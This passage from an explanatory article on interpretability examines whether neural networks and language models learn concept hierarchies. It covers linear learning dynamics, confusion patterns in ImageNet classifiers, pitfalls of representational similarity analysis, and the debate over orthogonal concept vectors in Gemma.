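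Each mode pairs a pattern across items with a pattern across features. The animal–plant mode links canary and salmon with moving, and oak and rose with having roots. The strength of a mode, s, is the square root of its eigenvalue. The last two columns below show how long a network takes to learn each mode, in units of a constant τ that depends on the learning rate and the number of examples.

| Pattern (canary, salmon, oak, rose) | What it separates | Eigenvalue | s | Time, two layers | Time, one layer |
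|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | nothing | 7 | 2.65 | 3.8 | 10.2 |
| 1, 1, −1, −1 | animals from plants | 3 | 1.73 | 5.6 | 9.8 |
| 1, −1, 0, 0 | canary from salmon | 1 | 1 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| 0, 0, 1, −1 | oak from rose | 1 | 1 | 9.2 | 9.2 |

The two-layer network learns the broad distinction well before the fine ones, while the one-layer network learns everything at about the same time. The difference comes from how the layers interact. A mode has a weight c in the first layer and d in the second, and its strength in the network is a = c × d. Training changes each weight in proportion to the other one and to the remaining error:

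τ dc/dt = d(s − a) and τ dd/dt = c(s − a)

If both weights start small and roughly equal, these combine into τ da/dt = 2a(s − a). While a is tiny it grows like compound interest, at a rate of 2s/τ, so stronger modes take off much sooner. The full solution, from a starting value of a₀, is

a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

and the time needed to learn a mode is about (τ/s) ln(s/ε), where ε is both the starting strength and the gap from s at which the mode counts as learned. The table uses 0.0001. With one layer the equation is τ db/dt = s − b, with no compounding, and the time is τ ln(s/ε). At 3.5τ, the two-layer network has learned 91% of the animal–plant mode but only 10% of the one that separates canary from salmon.

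This produces a curious error partway through training. The network's output for "flies" depends on which modes it has learned:

| Modes learned so far | canary | salmon | oak | rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the first | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| the first and animal–plant | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| all | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For a while the network partly predicts that salmon can fly, although no training example pairs salmon with flying and this prediction was weaker earlier in training. Saxe and colleagues compare this error to children believing that worms have bones. A one-layer network never makes this kind of error, because each of its predictions moves steadily towards its final value.

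A classifier instead takes features as input and outputs names. The names have no features in common, so all of the tree-like structure comes from the inputs. The theory's equations still give the same order for these four items, because each mode still initially grows at the rate 2s/τ. Given a canary's features, the network would first output 0.25 for every name, then 0.5 each for canary and salmon, and finally 1 for canary.

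Saxe and colleagues also proved that the network learns a tree's splits from the top down whenever the data are generated as follows. Each feature starts at the root as +1 or −1 with equal probability and passes down the branches, with the same small chance of changing sign at each step. Items with a more recent common ancestor therefore share more features. In such data every mode belongs to one level of the tree, and the network learns the modes from higher levels first because they are stronger. The constant chance of a sign change makes this the equal-rates case from biology, where clustering also recovers the right tree.

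### When a different grouping is stronger

According to this theory, a semantic tree should match the order of learning when the statistics of the training data follow that tree. In the four-item example, the animal–plant eigenvalue exceeds the canary–salmon one by twice the number of extra features that partners share compared with non-partners. If partners shared no more features than non-partners, the model would not learn the broad distinction earlier.

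The data can also favour a different grouping. Salmon and roses are often pink, and canaries and oaks both belong in woods. If "pink" and "woodland" are added to the feature table, the pattern that separates these two pairs has an eigenvalue of 3, the same as animal–plant. Adding another feature for each pair raises that eigenvalue to 5, while animal–plant stays at 3. The network then learns to separate woodland things from pink things before it separates animals from plants. In photographs the extra features might be backgrounds or textures, and in text they might be neighbouring words. WordNet's tree would stay the same despite these changes to the data. Dependence on the data may also help explain why Bertinetto and colleagues had much less success when they trained networks to follow a randomised hierarchy.

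Even when data is arranged like a tree, a network may not learn the broadest split first. Saxe and colleagues show that an intermediate level can be the strongest if its categories are opposites on many features. For example, if birds and fish differed sharply enough, a network could learn to separate them before it separated animals from plants.

Linear theory ranks distinctions by strength alone, but simplicity also matters in ordinary networks. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tested networks on data in which several features each predicted the label perfectly. The networks relied entirely on the simplest feature. Scrambling it reduced their performance to chance, while scrambling all the others did no harm. If a green background is easier to detect than an animal and predicts the labels equally well, a network may not use the concept "animal".

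The amount of training data can change which groupings a network learns. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest combined description of a rule and the data it has to explain. A complicated rule takes longer to describe, so it shortens the total only when there are enough examples for its better predictions to make up the difference. Their theory predicts that networks switch from simple, misleading shortcuts to complex features as the training set grows, and networks trained on their partly synthetic benchmark did so. Two networks with the same classes and the same WordNet tree could therefore group the classes differently because one was trained on more pictures.

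Language models learn from words in context, without a feature table. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, apply the same mathematics to a table of which words can follow which contexts, and find that the time to learn a mode is again inversely proportional to its strength. They trained a small language model on sentences that describe an organism and end in its name. The model separated animals from plants by the twentieth pass through the data, and later learned finer categories, such as living in water.

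However, the strongest groupings in ordinary text may have little to do with a taxonomy. When Zhao and Thrampoulidis used excerpts from simple stories and Wikipedia, the groups they could interpret were mostly grammatical, including past-tense verbs, prepositions and proper names. They attribute this partly to the small samples and short contexts. Many single modes had no clear meaning, and recognisable categories appeared only when the researchers combined several modes.

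### What the linear theory leaves out

A deep linear network can represent only linear relations between inputs and outputs, as *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) notes. Saxe and colleagues use inputs that simply identify each item, so their theory leaves out the hard part of vision, recognising a canary from pixels. They also assume small steps, small initial weights and squared error. They state that their solutions don't apply to a network that already has substantial knowledge, which excludes the common practice of training an already trained network further on new labels. For cross-entropy, the loss most classifiers and language models use, Zhao and Thrampoulidis point out that the modes affect one another during training, and nobody has solved the resulting equations even for very simple models.

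Nava and Wyart raise a different objection, that theories of supervised learning ignore how the data are distributed and so don't cover word embeddings learned from raw text.

The theory has some support beyond its assumptions. Saxe and colleagues compare it with an earlier simulation of a nonlinear network, which separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally individual items. But nonlinear steps can change which data matter. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) analysed whether networks that see red and blue squares and circles represent the change from circle to square in the same way for both colours. In a linear network, the arrangement of the inputs and that of the labels matter equally, and if the labels change with shape in the same way for both colours, the network eventually represents the change in the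 same way too.

That isn't always true for networks with ReLU, a common nonlinear step that replaces negative numbers with zero. In the case Yang and colleagues solved, such labels are enough only if the part of the shape difference that reverses between red and blue inputs is no stronger than the part that stays the same. More generally, they find that ReLU networks depend more on the inputs and less on the labels than linear theory predicts. Their case has two crossing categories rather than a tree, but if the result carries over to trees, giving a network neatly organised labels may do little to override how its input pictures group.

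### Learning first and computing first

Even where the theory holds exactly, a network that learns a broad distinction first doesn't necessarily compute it first. When the trained network receives "canary", the animal–plant mode and the canary–salmon mode pass through the same two layers in parallel, and neither is an input to the other. Setting the animal–plant mode to zero changes the "flies" outputs for canary, salmon and the two plants from 1, 0, 0 and 0 to 0.75, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.25, but canary's output is still 1 higher than salmon's.

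The network does use an animal–plant quantity, much as the second four-class network used A. In that sense it has a parent category, which is one of several parts it adds together. But it does not follow the sequence of steps that people usually take a tree to imply.

Similarities between items inside the network needn't reflect even this much. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, use the fact that the first layer can scramble its output in any reversible way if the second layer undoes the scrambling. This can change the similarities between items in the middle layer without changing the network's answers. On a task with a hierarchy of items, they chose weights that arranged the items in the middle layer in the shape of an elephant, and the network still answered correctly. Similarities have to reflect the task only under extra conditions, such as the weights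 being as small as possible overall. Training from small initial weights comes close to this, according to Saxe and colleagues, but training from large ones doesn't. Braun and colleagues also show that good performance on new data doesn't guarantee that similarities reflect the task.

The order in which a network learns features can distort the similarities between its representations. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe a network that learned to report two independent features of its input, one easy and one hard, and got both right on new examples. The last layer before the output handled both in the same way, but the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variation there and the hard one for about 5%. This was partly because the network had learned the easy feature first, and teaching it the hard one first narrowed the gap. *Learned feature representations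 are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports similar distortions for features that are more common in the training data. A tree made by clustering embeddings could therefore have a distinction near its root because the network learned it early or saw it often, even if finer distinctions matter just as much to the output.

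## Comparing a network's mistakes and similarities with human categories

ImageNet classifiers are ordinarily trained on 1,000 separate labels, with nothing to indicate that a beagle is a dog or an animal, but their mistakes still follow the human taxonomy. In *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017) ran publicly available convolutional networks, which detect small patterns anywhere in a picture, on ImageNet's validation pictures. They sorted each network's confusion matrix, its table of wrong answers, so that similar classes sat together. Two large blocks, natural objects and artifacts, contained more than 98% of the mistakes. WordNet's own ordering of the classes gave the same grouping, which matters because sorting a table until blocks appear could exaggerate them.

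Chance alone would account for some of the 98%. Malashin and colleagues count 522 of the 1,000 classes as artifacts. If the other 478 all count as natural, wrong labels picked at random would fall in the correct group, artifact or natural, about half the time, so 98% is far above chance.

Malashin and colleagues sorted the classes into three groups: artifacts, animals and everything else. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, chose the right class for 79% of pictures and a class in the right group for 97.7%, so about 89% of its mistakes were within the right group. With random groups of the same sizes, about 41% of its mistakes were.

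The match is looser lower in the tree. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Filus and Żarski (2025) trained six networks on Mini-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with 100 classes. For each mistake, they ranked the classes by their closeness to the right answer in WordNet and recorded where the wrong answer fell. On a scale where 1 is the closest, the mistakes averaged about 0.75. If the scale runs evenly down the list, random mistakes would average 0.5, and a network that picked at random from the closer half of the classes would also average 0.75. The score is therefore compatible with mistakes that stay within the right broad category but follow few of the finer divisions below it.

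### Broad categories appear early in training

Malashin and colleagues also followed networks through training and found that ResNet-50 needed 6 passes through the data to reach 95% of its best accuracy on the three WordNet groups, and 64 on the random groups. They saw the same tendency in three other image classifiers, on a second collection of photographs with 20 broader categories, and in a language model that sorted texts by topic. Saxe and colleagues derived the same order for linear networks trained on tree-like data.

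But none of these classifiers has an output for "animal". Malashin and colleagues took the network's single best label and looked up its group, so a half-trained network that labels a beagle "tabby cat" counts as correctly identifying an animal. They therefore measured how early in training the network's mistakes start to fall within the right group.

Alsallakh and colleagues report that early layers develop detectors that separate the high-level groups quite well, which suggests that a trained network might also work through the categories in this order, identifying the animal in early layers and the breed in later ones. Malashin and colleagues checked with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the output of one layer. Probes on higher layers did better on both the broad groups and the individual classes, and no intermediate layer matched the higher ones even on the three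 broad groups. Both reports can be true, since early layers can separate the groups quite well and later layers can still do better. But the probe results don't support the idea that a network settles on "animal" halfway up. Probes are also limited evidence of how a network computes, because a successful probe only shows that the information is present in a layer, and later layers may not use it.

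The match with WordNet also gets worse towards the end of training. Malashin and colleagues correlated distances between classes in the network with path lengths between them in WordNet. The correlation rose quickly over the first 5 passes, peaked at 0.6 in the middle of training and then fell. Filus and Żarski found that the match for class weights also rose quickly and then fell slightly. They suggest that training may be pushing similar classes apart, which reduces confusion between them, or that the network may be learning relations WordNet doesn't capture well, such as two things often appearing together. The first explanation fits the drift towards equal angles that Papyan and colleagues observed.

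A tree clustered from a half-trained network may look more sensible than one from the fully trained network, even though the fully trained network makes fewer mistakes. If agreement with WordNet were a sign that a network decides by category, we would have to conclude that the network does so less as it improves.

### Reading a taxonomy off a network

Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski (2025), in *Semantic Depth Matters*, tried to measure how specific a network's groupings are. They trained eight networks on Mini-ImageNet and computed the cosine between each pair of class weights. They grouped the classes and kept just enough of the strongest links to connect each group. For each linked pair, they found the most specific WordNet concept covering both classes and counted its depth from the root. The average, which they call semantic depth, was between 6.7 and 7.7 for the networks, and between 8.4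 and 9.1 when they applied the same procedure to WordNet's own similarities.

Filus and colleagues conclude that the networks' hierarchies are highly specific, which seems to overstate the result. On WordNet's path to "golden retriever", "animal" is at depth 7, "chordate" at 8 and "dog" at 14. On the path to "garbage truck", "container" is at depth 7 and "truck" at 11. An average of 7 could therefore come from links that join one animal to any other. The WordNet figures show that even a perfect match would score only about 9 on these classes, but Filus and colleagues give no figure for a shuffled hierarchy, so we don't know what score to expect by chance.

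In a more surprising side result, DINOv2, a network trained on unlabeled pictures, scored between 7.5 and 7.8. It has no class weights, so the comparison used its features instead. Much of the structure must therefore be available in the pictures themselves.

Horta, Sobczyk and colleagues, in *Semantic Interpretability of Convolutional Neural Networks by Taxonomy Extraction*, looked beyond the last layer. Their method has four steps.

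1. Link pairs of neurons whose activity rises and falls together across test pictures, keeping correlations above 0.3. The output neurons, one per class, are part of this graph.
2. Turn each neuron's position in the graph into a list of numbers.
3. Apply agglomerative clustering to these lists.
4. Match the clusters to WordNet concepts as well as possible, and discard clusters without a match.

They scored the resulting taxonomy by its overlap with WordNet, where 1 is a perfect match. The "direct" score counts only links from a concept to its immediate parent, while the "transitive" one counts links to all its ancestors. These are their best scores with one of two ways of doing step 2:

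| Data | Network | Direct | Transitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-16, untrained | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-16 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | VGG-16, untrained | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| ImageNet | VGG-16 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Training clearly matters, especially for the transitive score on ImageNet. But a network with random weights gets about half the direct score of a trained one with the same design. This is probably partly because step 4 picks the names that fit best. It may also be because similar pictures cause similar activity even in an untrained network.

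The correlation also depends on the method. When Horta and colleagues correlated class similarity in the graph with closeness in WordNet, ResNet-152 scored 0.43 with one version of step 2 and 0.54 with the other. Scores for all the ordinary networks ranged from 0.09 to 0.54. Horta and colleagues present the extracted taxonomies as explanations of the networks' decisions, but their score measures agreement with WordNet, so it is evidence about plausibility rather than faithfulness.

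### Bird with cat, or bird with plane

A bird is closer in meaning to a cat than to a plane, but it often looks more like a plane in images because birds and planes both tend to appear against the sky. In WordNet, birds and cats are both covered by "vertebrate", at depth 9. The most specific concept that covers birds and planes is "whole", which is at depth 4 and also covers garbage trucks.

The two kinds of similarity usually go together. Filus and Żarski cite Deselaers and Ferrari (2011) to support the view that some relationship between them is natural. Related animals tend to have similar bodies, and tools with the same function often have similar shapes. But the correlations with WordNet in these studies reach only about 0.6, which leaves room for many exceptions.

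Filus and colleagues looked for classes that a network links but WordNet places far apart, and found several. One network had similar weights for "robin" and "stage", perhaps because sky appears behind both and some instruments look like the branches robins sit on. Another linked coral reefs to a reef fish called the rock beauty, and also to boletes, mushrooms that grow in coral-like clumps. To explain a link, they picked out the pictures of each class that best and worst matched the other class's weights. For the reef and the fish, the worst matches were a reef photographed from far away and a fish out of water, which suggests that the network associates the two because they share a scene. These explanations are interpretations of a handful of pictures, and nobody removed the sky from the robin pictures to see whether the link disappeared.

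Filus and colleagues treat such links as possible deficiencies in the network. They may well be, but if the network uses sky as evidence for "robin", a faithful tree has to show the link. A branch that matches human categories can also mislead. A network might put bird next to cat because both often appear in gardens, and the branch would look the same as one based on anatomy.

### Different cues, same similarities

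Neuroscientists commonly compare two systems using representational similarity analysis (RSA). They show the same pictures to both systems, for example a network and a monkey, and compute how different each system's responses are for every pair of pictures. The RSA score is the correlation between the two sets of differences. A high score means that pairs of pictures that produce similar responses in one system tend to produce similar responses in the other.

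Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, tested whether a high score implies that both systems use the same features. They trained one network normally on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For other networks, they added a single coloured pixel to every picture, whose position indicated the class. These networks learned to rely on the pixel, classifying perfectly with it and no better than chance without it.

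The score depended on where the pixels were placed. When classes that were close together in the normal network had pixels that were close together in the picture, the score between the pixel network and the normal one was about as high as between two normal networks. It was much lower when the pixel positions were unrelated to the normal network's similarities or ran opposite to them. In a similar experiment, a network that used a small patch instead of a pixel matched recordings from the visual cortex of macaques as well as an ordinary image classifier did.

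Dujmović and colleagues ran an experiment that used only a taxonomy to place the pixels, in response to the fair objection that nobody would come across such carefully placed pixels in practice. They arranged the pictures' six categories in a tree. In one arrangement, pixels for inanimate things went near the top of the picture and pixels for animate things near the bottom, with humans on the left, animals on the right, and separate places for faces and bodies. The network trained on these pixels matched human brain responses as well as a network trained on natural pictures did. The match was significantly worse when each category's pixel had a random position.

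The random positions act much like a shuffled hierarchy, and a network with the tree-like arrangement would pass that control. Clustering its responses could well give a sensible tree, with animate things on one branch, even though the network uses only the pixel's position. Real cues can have the same effect. Dogs and cats are more like each other than like planes and ships in shape, colour and texture, so a network that relied on any one of these could produce roughly the same tree.

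The pixel networks scored low against the normal network when the pixels were removed from the pictures, which exposed their reliance on the pixels. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* therefore recommends altering pictures on purpose to separate cues that normally occur together. Dujmović and colleagues don't claim that such confounds explain existing results, since finding out would require identifying the actual cue in each case. *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* (2024) adds that different similarity measures match up different mechanisms in the network and the brain, and that the method doesn't determine which of these mechanisms matters for recognising objects.

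### Features that take up little room

Systems that compute the same thing can also look different. Lampinen and colleagues trained small networks to report either easy features of their input, such as the value of one entry, or hard ones, such as whether the sum of four entries is odd. Networks trained on the same hard features looked less similar to each other than to networks trained on easier features of the same entries. A network that had learned both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to a network that had learned only the easy feature.

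This happens because the easy feature accounts for most of the variation in the representation, although the network's answers depend on both features. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, the researchers changed the network's internal activity along the direction of each feature. They could reverse its answer about either feature for every input without affecting the other answer, and the hard feature needed a smaller change. When they kept only the two directions in which the representation varied most, the network's answers were still perfect for the easy feature but no better than chance for the hard one until they kept at least four.

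Their experiment with English sentences may matter more for concept hierarchies. Networks had to report several features of each sentence, including which noun was the subject and whether it was singular or plural. The noun's identity accounted for much more of the variation in the networks' activity just before the output than its grammatical number did. The researchers think this is partly because a feature with many possible values takes up more of the representation than one with two. A parent category such as "animal or not" has only two values, so it could have little effect on which items a network represents as similar, even if the network computes it reliably.

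These effects have no simple correction. Using cosine distance instead of ordinary distance gave similar results, and the distortions don't always favour the feature that is easiest to learn. When networks had to report the colour, texture and shape of a single object, colour was the easiest to learn. It took up the largest share of the representation in plain convolutional networks, but shape took up the largest share in ResNets.

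### What similarities can predict

Similarities are still useful, as Lampinen and colleagues say. The easy features that dominate the representation affect the network's answers, and two networks that look alike because they share an easy feature do share part of their computation. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) found that similarity analysis was most sensitive to the feature a network had been trained to report, even when another feature was fairly strongly correlated with it.

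Similarities between class weights also predict mistakes. Filus and colleagues compared the strongest links between class weights with the most frequent confusions, and found more overlap in networks with greater semantic depth. This trend comes from only eight networks, but Filus and Żarski also found that networks mostly confuse classes with similar weights. Someone could therefore guess from the weights which classes a network will confuse, without running it on any images. Computing the semantic depth for 100 classes takes less than a tenth of a second.

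These studies support the error claim and the geometry claim, and show a connection between the two. They don't test the substitution claim, because none of them replaced a network with a tree, and they don't settle the mechanism claim.

A network's mistakes can match human categories even if it computes no animal score. Suppose that, in the flat network with four classes, photographs of cats give embeddings scattered randomly around cat's row of weights. All the rows have the same length, so the nearest embedding at which another class ties with cat is halfway between the two rows. Its distance from cat's row is 1 for dog and 2.1 for car. The network will therefore mistake cats for dogs much more often than for cars.

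## Hierarchies in the geometry of language models

Clustering the rows of weights for a language model's words produces a tree. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) instead started with what a vector for "animal" should do and derived how the vectors for a hierarchy must be arranged. They found that arrangement for more than 900 WordNet concepts, but other researchers soon found much the same arrangement where there was no hierarchy.

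### From a list of words to a vector

Park and colleagues associate each concept with a set of tokens, which are words or word fragments. "Mammal" is below "animal" in the hierarchy because every mammal word is also an animal word. Adding the animal vector to the embedding of a text should make animal words more likely to come next, without changing their odds relative to each other. If the vector also favoured "dog" over "cat", it would represent a mixture of animal and dog.

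This requirement fixes how the vector relates to each word. The score of a word w is the dot product of the text's embedding and the word's row, g(w), and the log-odds between two words is the difference between their scores. Adding a vector v to the embedding therefore changes the log-odds of "dog" against "cat" by v · g(dog) − v · g(cat). The odds stay the same only if these two products are equal, so every animal word must have the same product with v. This makes "cat" exactly as much an animal as "dog". All other words must share a second value, which a suitable choice of origin sets to zero.

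Park and colleagues acknowledge that training is unlikely to produce such a perfect vector. They estimate each concept's vector with a variant of linear discriminant analysis, which looks for a direction along which the concept's words are close together and far from zero. They then scale the vector so that, ideally, the concept's words are at 1 and all other words are at 0.

### Whitening and right angles

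Angles between vectors depend on the units, as they did for the animal quantity A in the second four-class network. Here, someone can stretch or shear the word rows in any reversible way, apply the opposite change to the text embeddings, and get the same probability for every word. The model's outputs therefore don't determine which vectors are at right angles.

Park and colleagues choose units in which concepts that can vary independently, such as the language of the output and the sex of the person it refers to, should be at right angles. They estimate these units by whitening the vocabulary:

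g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − E[γ])

Here γ(y) is the original row for token y, E[γ] is the average row, and Cov(γ) measures how the entries vary together. Whitening subtracts the average row and then rescales the space so that the vocabulary is spread equally in every direction.

The difference between the mammal vector and the animal vector is a direction that favours mammals over other animals. Adding the animal vector mustn't change those odds, so it can't have any component in that direction:

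ℓ_animal · (ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) = 0

By the same reasoning, the animal vector is at right angles to the difference between the mammal and bird vectors, and the step from animal to mammal is at right angles to the step from mammal to dog. A child concept's vector is then its parent's vector plus a refinement in a new direction.

### What the WordNet concepts looked like

The main tests used Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google with a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, each represented by a row of 2,048 numbers. Park and colleagues kept the WordNet concepts that had at least 50 words in that vocabulary, which left 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts.

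They fitted each vector to 70% of the concept's words and tested it on the rest. The held-out words scored near 1, and random words scored near 0. After they shuffled the rows among the words, the held-out words also scored near 0. Concepts close together in WordNet had similar vectors, and the cosine between a parent and the child-minus-parent difference was near 0. LLaMA-3-8B, a larger open model from Meta, gave similar results for nouns.

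They also calculated how adding a parent-level vector would change the log-odds between words. The last column gives the average change one level down and its standard deviation across word pairs.

| Vector added | Change for that contrast | Contrast one level down | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant to animal | 5.13 | mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid to solid | 9.83 | crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
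| scientist to contestant | 14.42 | athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

A change of 5.13 multiplies the odds of an animal word against a plant word by about 170. The average change for mammals and reptiles is tiny, but a pair one standard deviation from the average has its odds multiplied or divided by more than 3. The vectors were fitted to all of each concept's words, including those in the table, so the contrast is probably clearer than it would be for new words.

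Constant odds within a pair also don't guarantee constant probabilities, because the softmax divides by a sum over the whole vocabulary. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of their group's earlier work in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*. When they added a vector for third-person verbs to a newer Gemma model, some of the probability moved to unrelated words such as "to". They now argue that a flat geometry of straight lines and fixed angles can't capture how such models encode meaning.

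### The same shapes from nonsense

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, ran the same analysis on five made-up categories, each a list of roughly 100 unrelated things. These categories showed the same right angles as the animal categories. The animal categories also showed right angles when random numbers replaced Gemma's trained weights.

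One reason is that random vectors with many entries are nearly always close to perpendicular. The cosine between two random vectors of length 1 with n entries is a sum of n products, one for each entry. Each product averages zero and has a variance of about 1/n², so the sum has a variance of about 1/n and a standard deviation of about 1/√n. With 4 entries, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the vectors can be at almost any angle. With Gemma's 2,048 entries, it is 0.022, and about 95% of random pairs are within 2.5 degrees of a right angle.

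Whitening adds to the effect. In the flat network with four classes, the cosines between pairs ranged from 0 to 0.78 before whitening and were all −1/3 afterwards, as in the limit that Papyan and colleagues described. If each parent is the average of its children, the animal vector is then exactly perpendicular to the difference between cat and animal. But the average of cat and car is also exactly perpendicular to the difference between cat and that average. Any tree passes this perpendicularity test, because whitening has removed the similarities that made one tree better than another.

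Whitening can't remove every similarity between token vectors in Gemma, because the model has about 125 times as many tokens as dimensions. If the whitened vectors are equally long, the typical size of the cosine between two of them must be about 0.022, whatever the model has learned. But particular pairs can still be far more similar than that, so a useful test has to look at which words are similar.

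Park and colleagues represent a set of alternatives, such as mammal, bird and fish, by the shape with their vectors as its corners. In natural cases this should be a simplex, which is a triangle for three alternatives, a tetrahedron for four, and so on. The critics pointed out that random vectors in 2,048 dimensions almost always form a simplex too, since three vectors form a triangle unless they lie on a line. Their nonsense categories also formed simplices. In the comments on *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the critique, a reader reported that randomly drawn Gemma tokens formed simplices as well, but smaller ones than animals did, so the size may carry information that the shape doesn't.

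The critics' example of joy and sadness is weaker. They reported that the two looked perpendicular, although opposites should point in opposite directions. One of the original researchers replied in the same comments that the plot didn't include a vector for joy, and that the cosine between joy and sadness was 0.22. That value is positive and ten times what is typical for random vectors. The first version of the paper lacked baselines, as the researcher conceded, but the published version has several.

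### What the shuffled controls establish

The first added control replaces each parent with a random concept. The cosine then moves far from 0, which Park and colleagues take as evidence that high dimensions alone don't explain the right angles. But two unrelated vectors of equal length, w and r, would also give a cosine far from 0. They are nearly perpendicular, so (w − r) · r is about −|r|², and the cosine between w − r and r is about −1/√2, or −0.71. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes that this contrast mostly reflects a random vector's nonzero length.

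The second control shuffles the rows among the words but keeps the WordNet sets, and the right angles remain. Park and colleagues explain why in an appendix. Suppose a parent contains dog, sandwich, running, France, scientist and diamond, and its child contains the first three. Suppose also that the words have perpendicular vectors of length 1, and that each concept is represented by the average of its words' vectors. The parent's dot product with itself is 6 × (1/6)² = 1/6. The child's dot product with the parent is 3 × (1/3) × (1/6), which is also 1/6. The difference between child and parent is therefore perpendicular to the parent, even though the words have nothing in common.

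To break this link, they drew a separate random 70% of the words for each concept, so that a child's words were no longer all among its parent's. The right angles remained for the real rows but not for the shuffled ones. This is their best evidence, but a calculation with simple averages suggests that it shows less than it seems to. If a parent has 100 unrelated words and a child has 50 of them, the samples contain 70 and 35 words and share about 24.5. The child's product with the parent is then 0.010, the parent's product with itself is 0.014, and the cosine between the parent and the difference (child minus parent) is −0.24. If all 100 words also have a common component that makes up a fifth of each word's squared length, the cosine shrinks to −0.06, which is close to a right angle, even if the child is a random half of the parent's words.

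So the real rows could pass this test just because animal words have something in common, whether or not "mammal" is a meaningful group within them. (The discriminant method differs from averaging, so these figures are only a guide to Gemma.)

Two other results are more reliable. Any 100 words can look like a category if the same words are used to fit and test the vector, because 2,048 dimensions leave plenty of room to separate them from the rest. But the vectors also worked on held-out words, and only with the real rows. The similarity between siblings also disappeared after shuffling, while the similarity between parents and children partly remained because they share words. Gemma's word rows therefore contain information about WordNet's groups. The evidence for exact right angles is much weaker, and they also disappeared when Park and colleagues skipped whitening.

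Averaging could also account for some results from other layers. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (Shang, Tang et al., 2026) studied 25 vision models and 19 language models, representing each concept by the average of its members. The child-minus-parent difference was nearly perpendicular to the parent at every layer, and the differences for siblings had an average cosine of about −0.30. But if a parent is the average of four children, their differences from it add up to zero, and if those differences are equally long, their average cosine must be −1/3.

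### A hierarchy from counting words

Nobody has to build a hierarchy into a model for its word rows to contain one. Nava and Wyart start from how often two words appear near each other:

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

P_ij is the probability of finding words i and j together, and P_i and P_j are their separate probabilities. M is 0 when the words occur together as often as expected by chance, and higher when they occur together more often. In English Wikipedia, the average M falls steadily with the number of WordNet links between two words. The fitted curve, 1.967e^(−1.235d) for d links, gives 0.57 for one link, 0.17 for two and 0.05 for three.

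Word2vec, an older method that learns word embeddings from neighbouring words, in effect keeps the strongest eigenvectors of this table. For a seven-word tree with organism at the top, plant and animal below it, and flower, tree, bird and fish at the bottom, the fitted curve gives these patterns:

| What the pattern separates | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| nothing (all words have the same sign) | 3.47 |
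| the animal branch from the plant branch | 2.71 |
| bird from fish | 1.80 |
| flower from tree | 1.80 |

The bird–fish figure is 1.80 because bird has 1.97 with itself and 0.17 with fish. Every other word is equally far from both, so its contributions cancel. The broad split is stronger because the words within each branch reinforce one another. Nava and Wyart prove that the main splits run from broad to fine in any regular tree if M is positive and depends only on distance, falling as distance grows. Saxe and colleagues derived a similar order for when a network learns each distinction, but this one ranks distinctions by how much they spread out the finished embeddings.

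To test the prediction, they sampled thousands of 15-word trees from WordNet and compared the predicted patterns with those in embeddings computed from the Wikipedia counts. The match was well above what they got after shuffling the words across the vocabulary, and Gemma's word rows matched well too. The real arrangement also did better than a stricter control that shuffled the words only within each tree. The theory shows that word counts are enough to produce the geometry, but it doesn't prove that Gemma's geometry came from them, because it doesn't describe how a language model trains. It also leaves out ambiguous words.

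Agreement between models also suggests that the data matter. Shang and colleagues rotated pairs of language models into the same coordinates and found that the direction from one concept to another had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 across models. The average was 0.73 for vision models and near zero for networks with random weights.

Nava and Wyart disagree with Park and colleagues about whether the right angles are exact. In Park and colleagues' account, ideal concept vectors are exactly perpendicular to their refinements, and deviations are imperfections. In Nava and Wyart's co-occurrence model, the angles are only close to 90 degrees even with all noise removed, so deviations in a real model aren't departures from an exact structure. The experiments can't easily settle this, because both accounts predict cosines near 0, and averaging also produces them under many conditions. The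 co-occurrence account has the advantage of also predicting the order of the splits, and the shuffled controls test that prediction more severely than the one about angles.

Nava and Wyart made their embeddings by counting words and computing eigenvectors. Animals and plants separate in these embeddings much as they do in Gemma, even though the embeddings are only a table of numbers that doesn't choose a next word or anything else. So the separation in Gemma can't show that the model decides between animals and plants before it decides between cat and dog.

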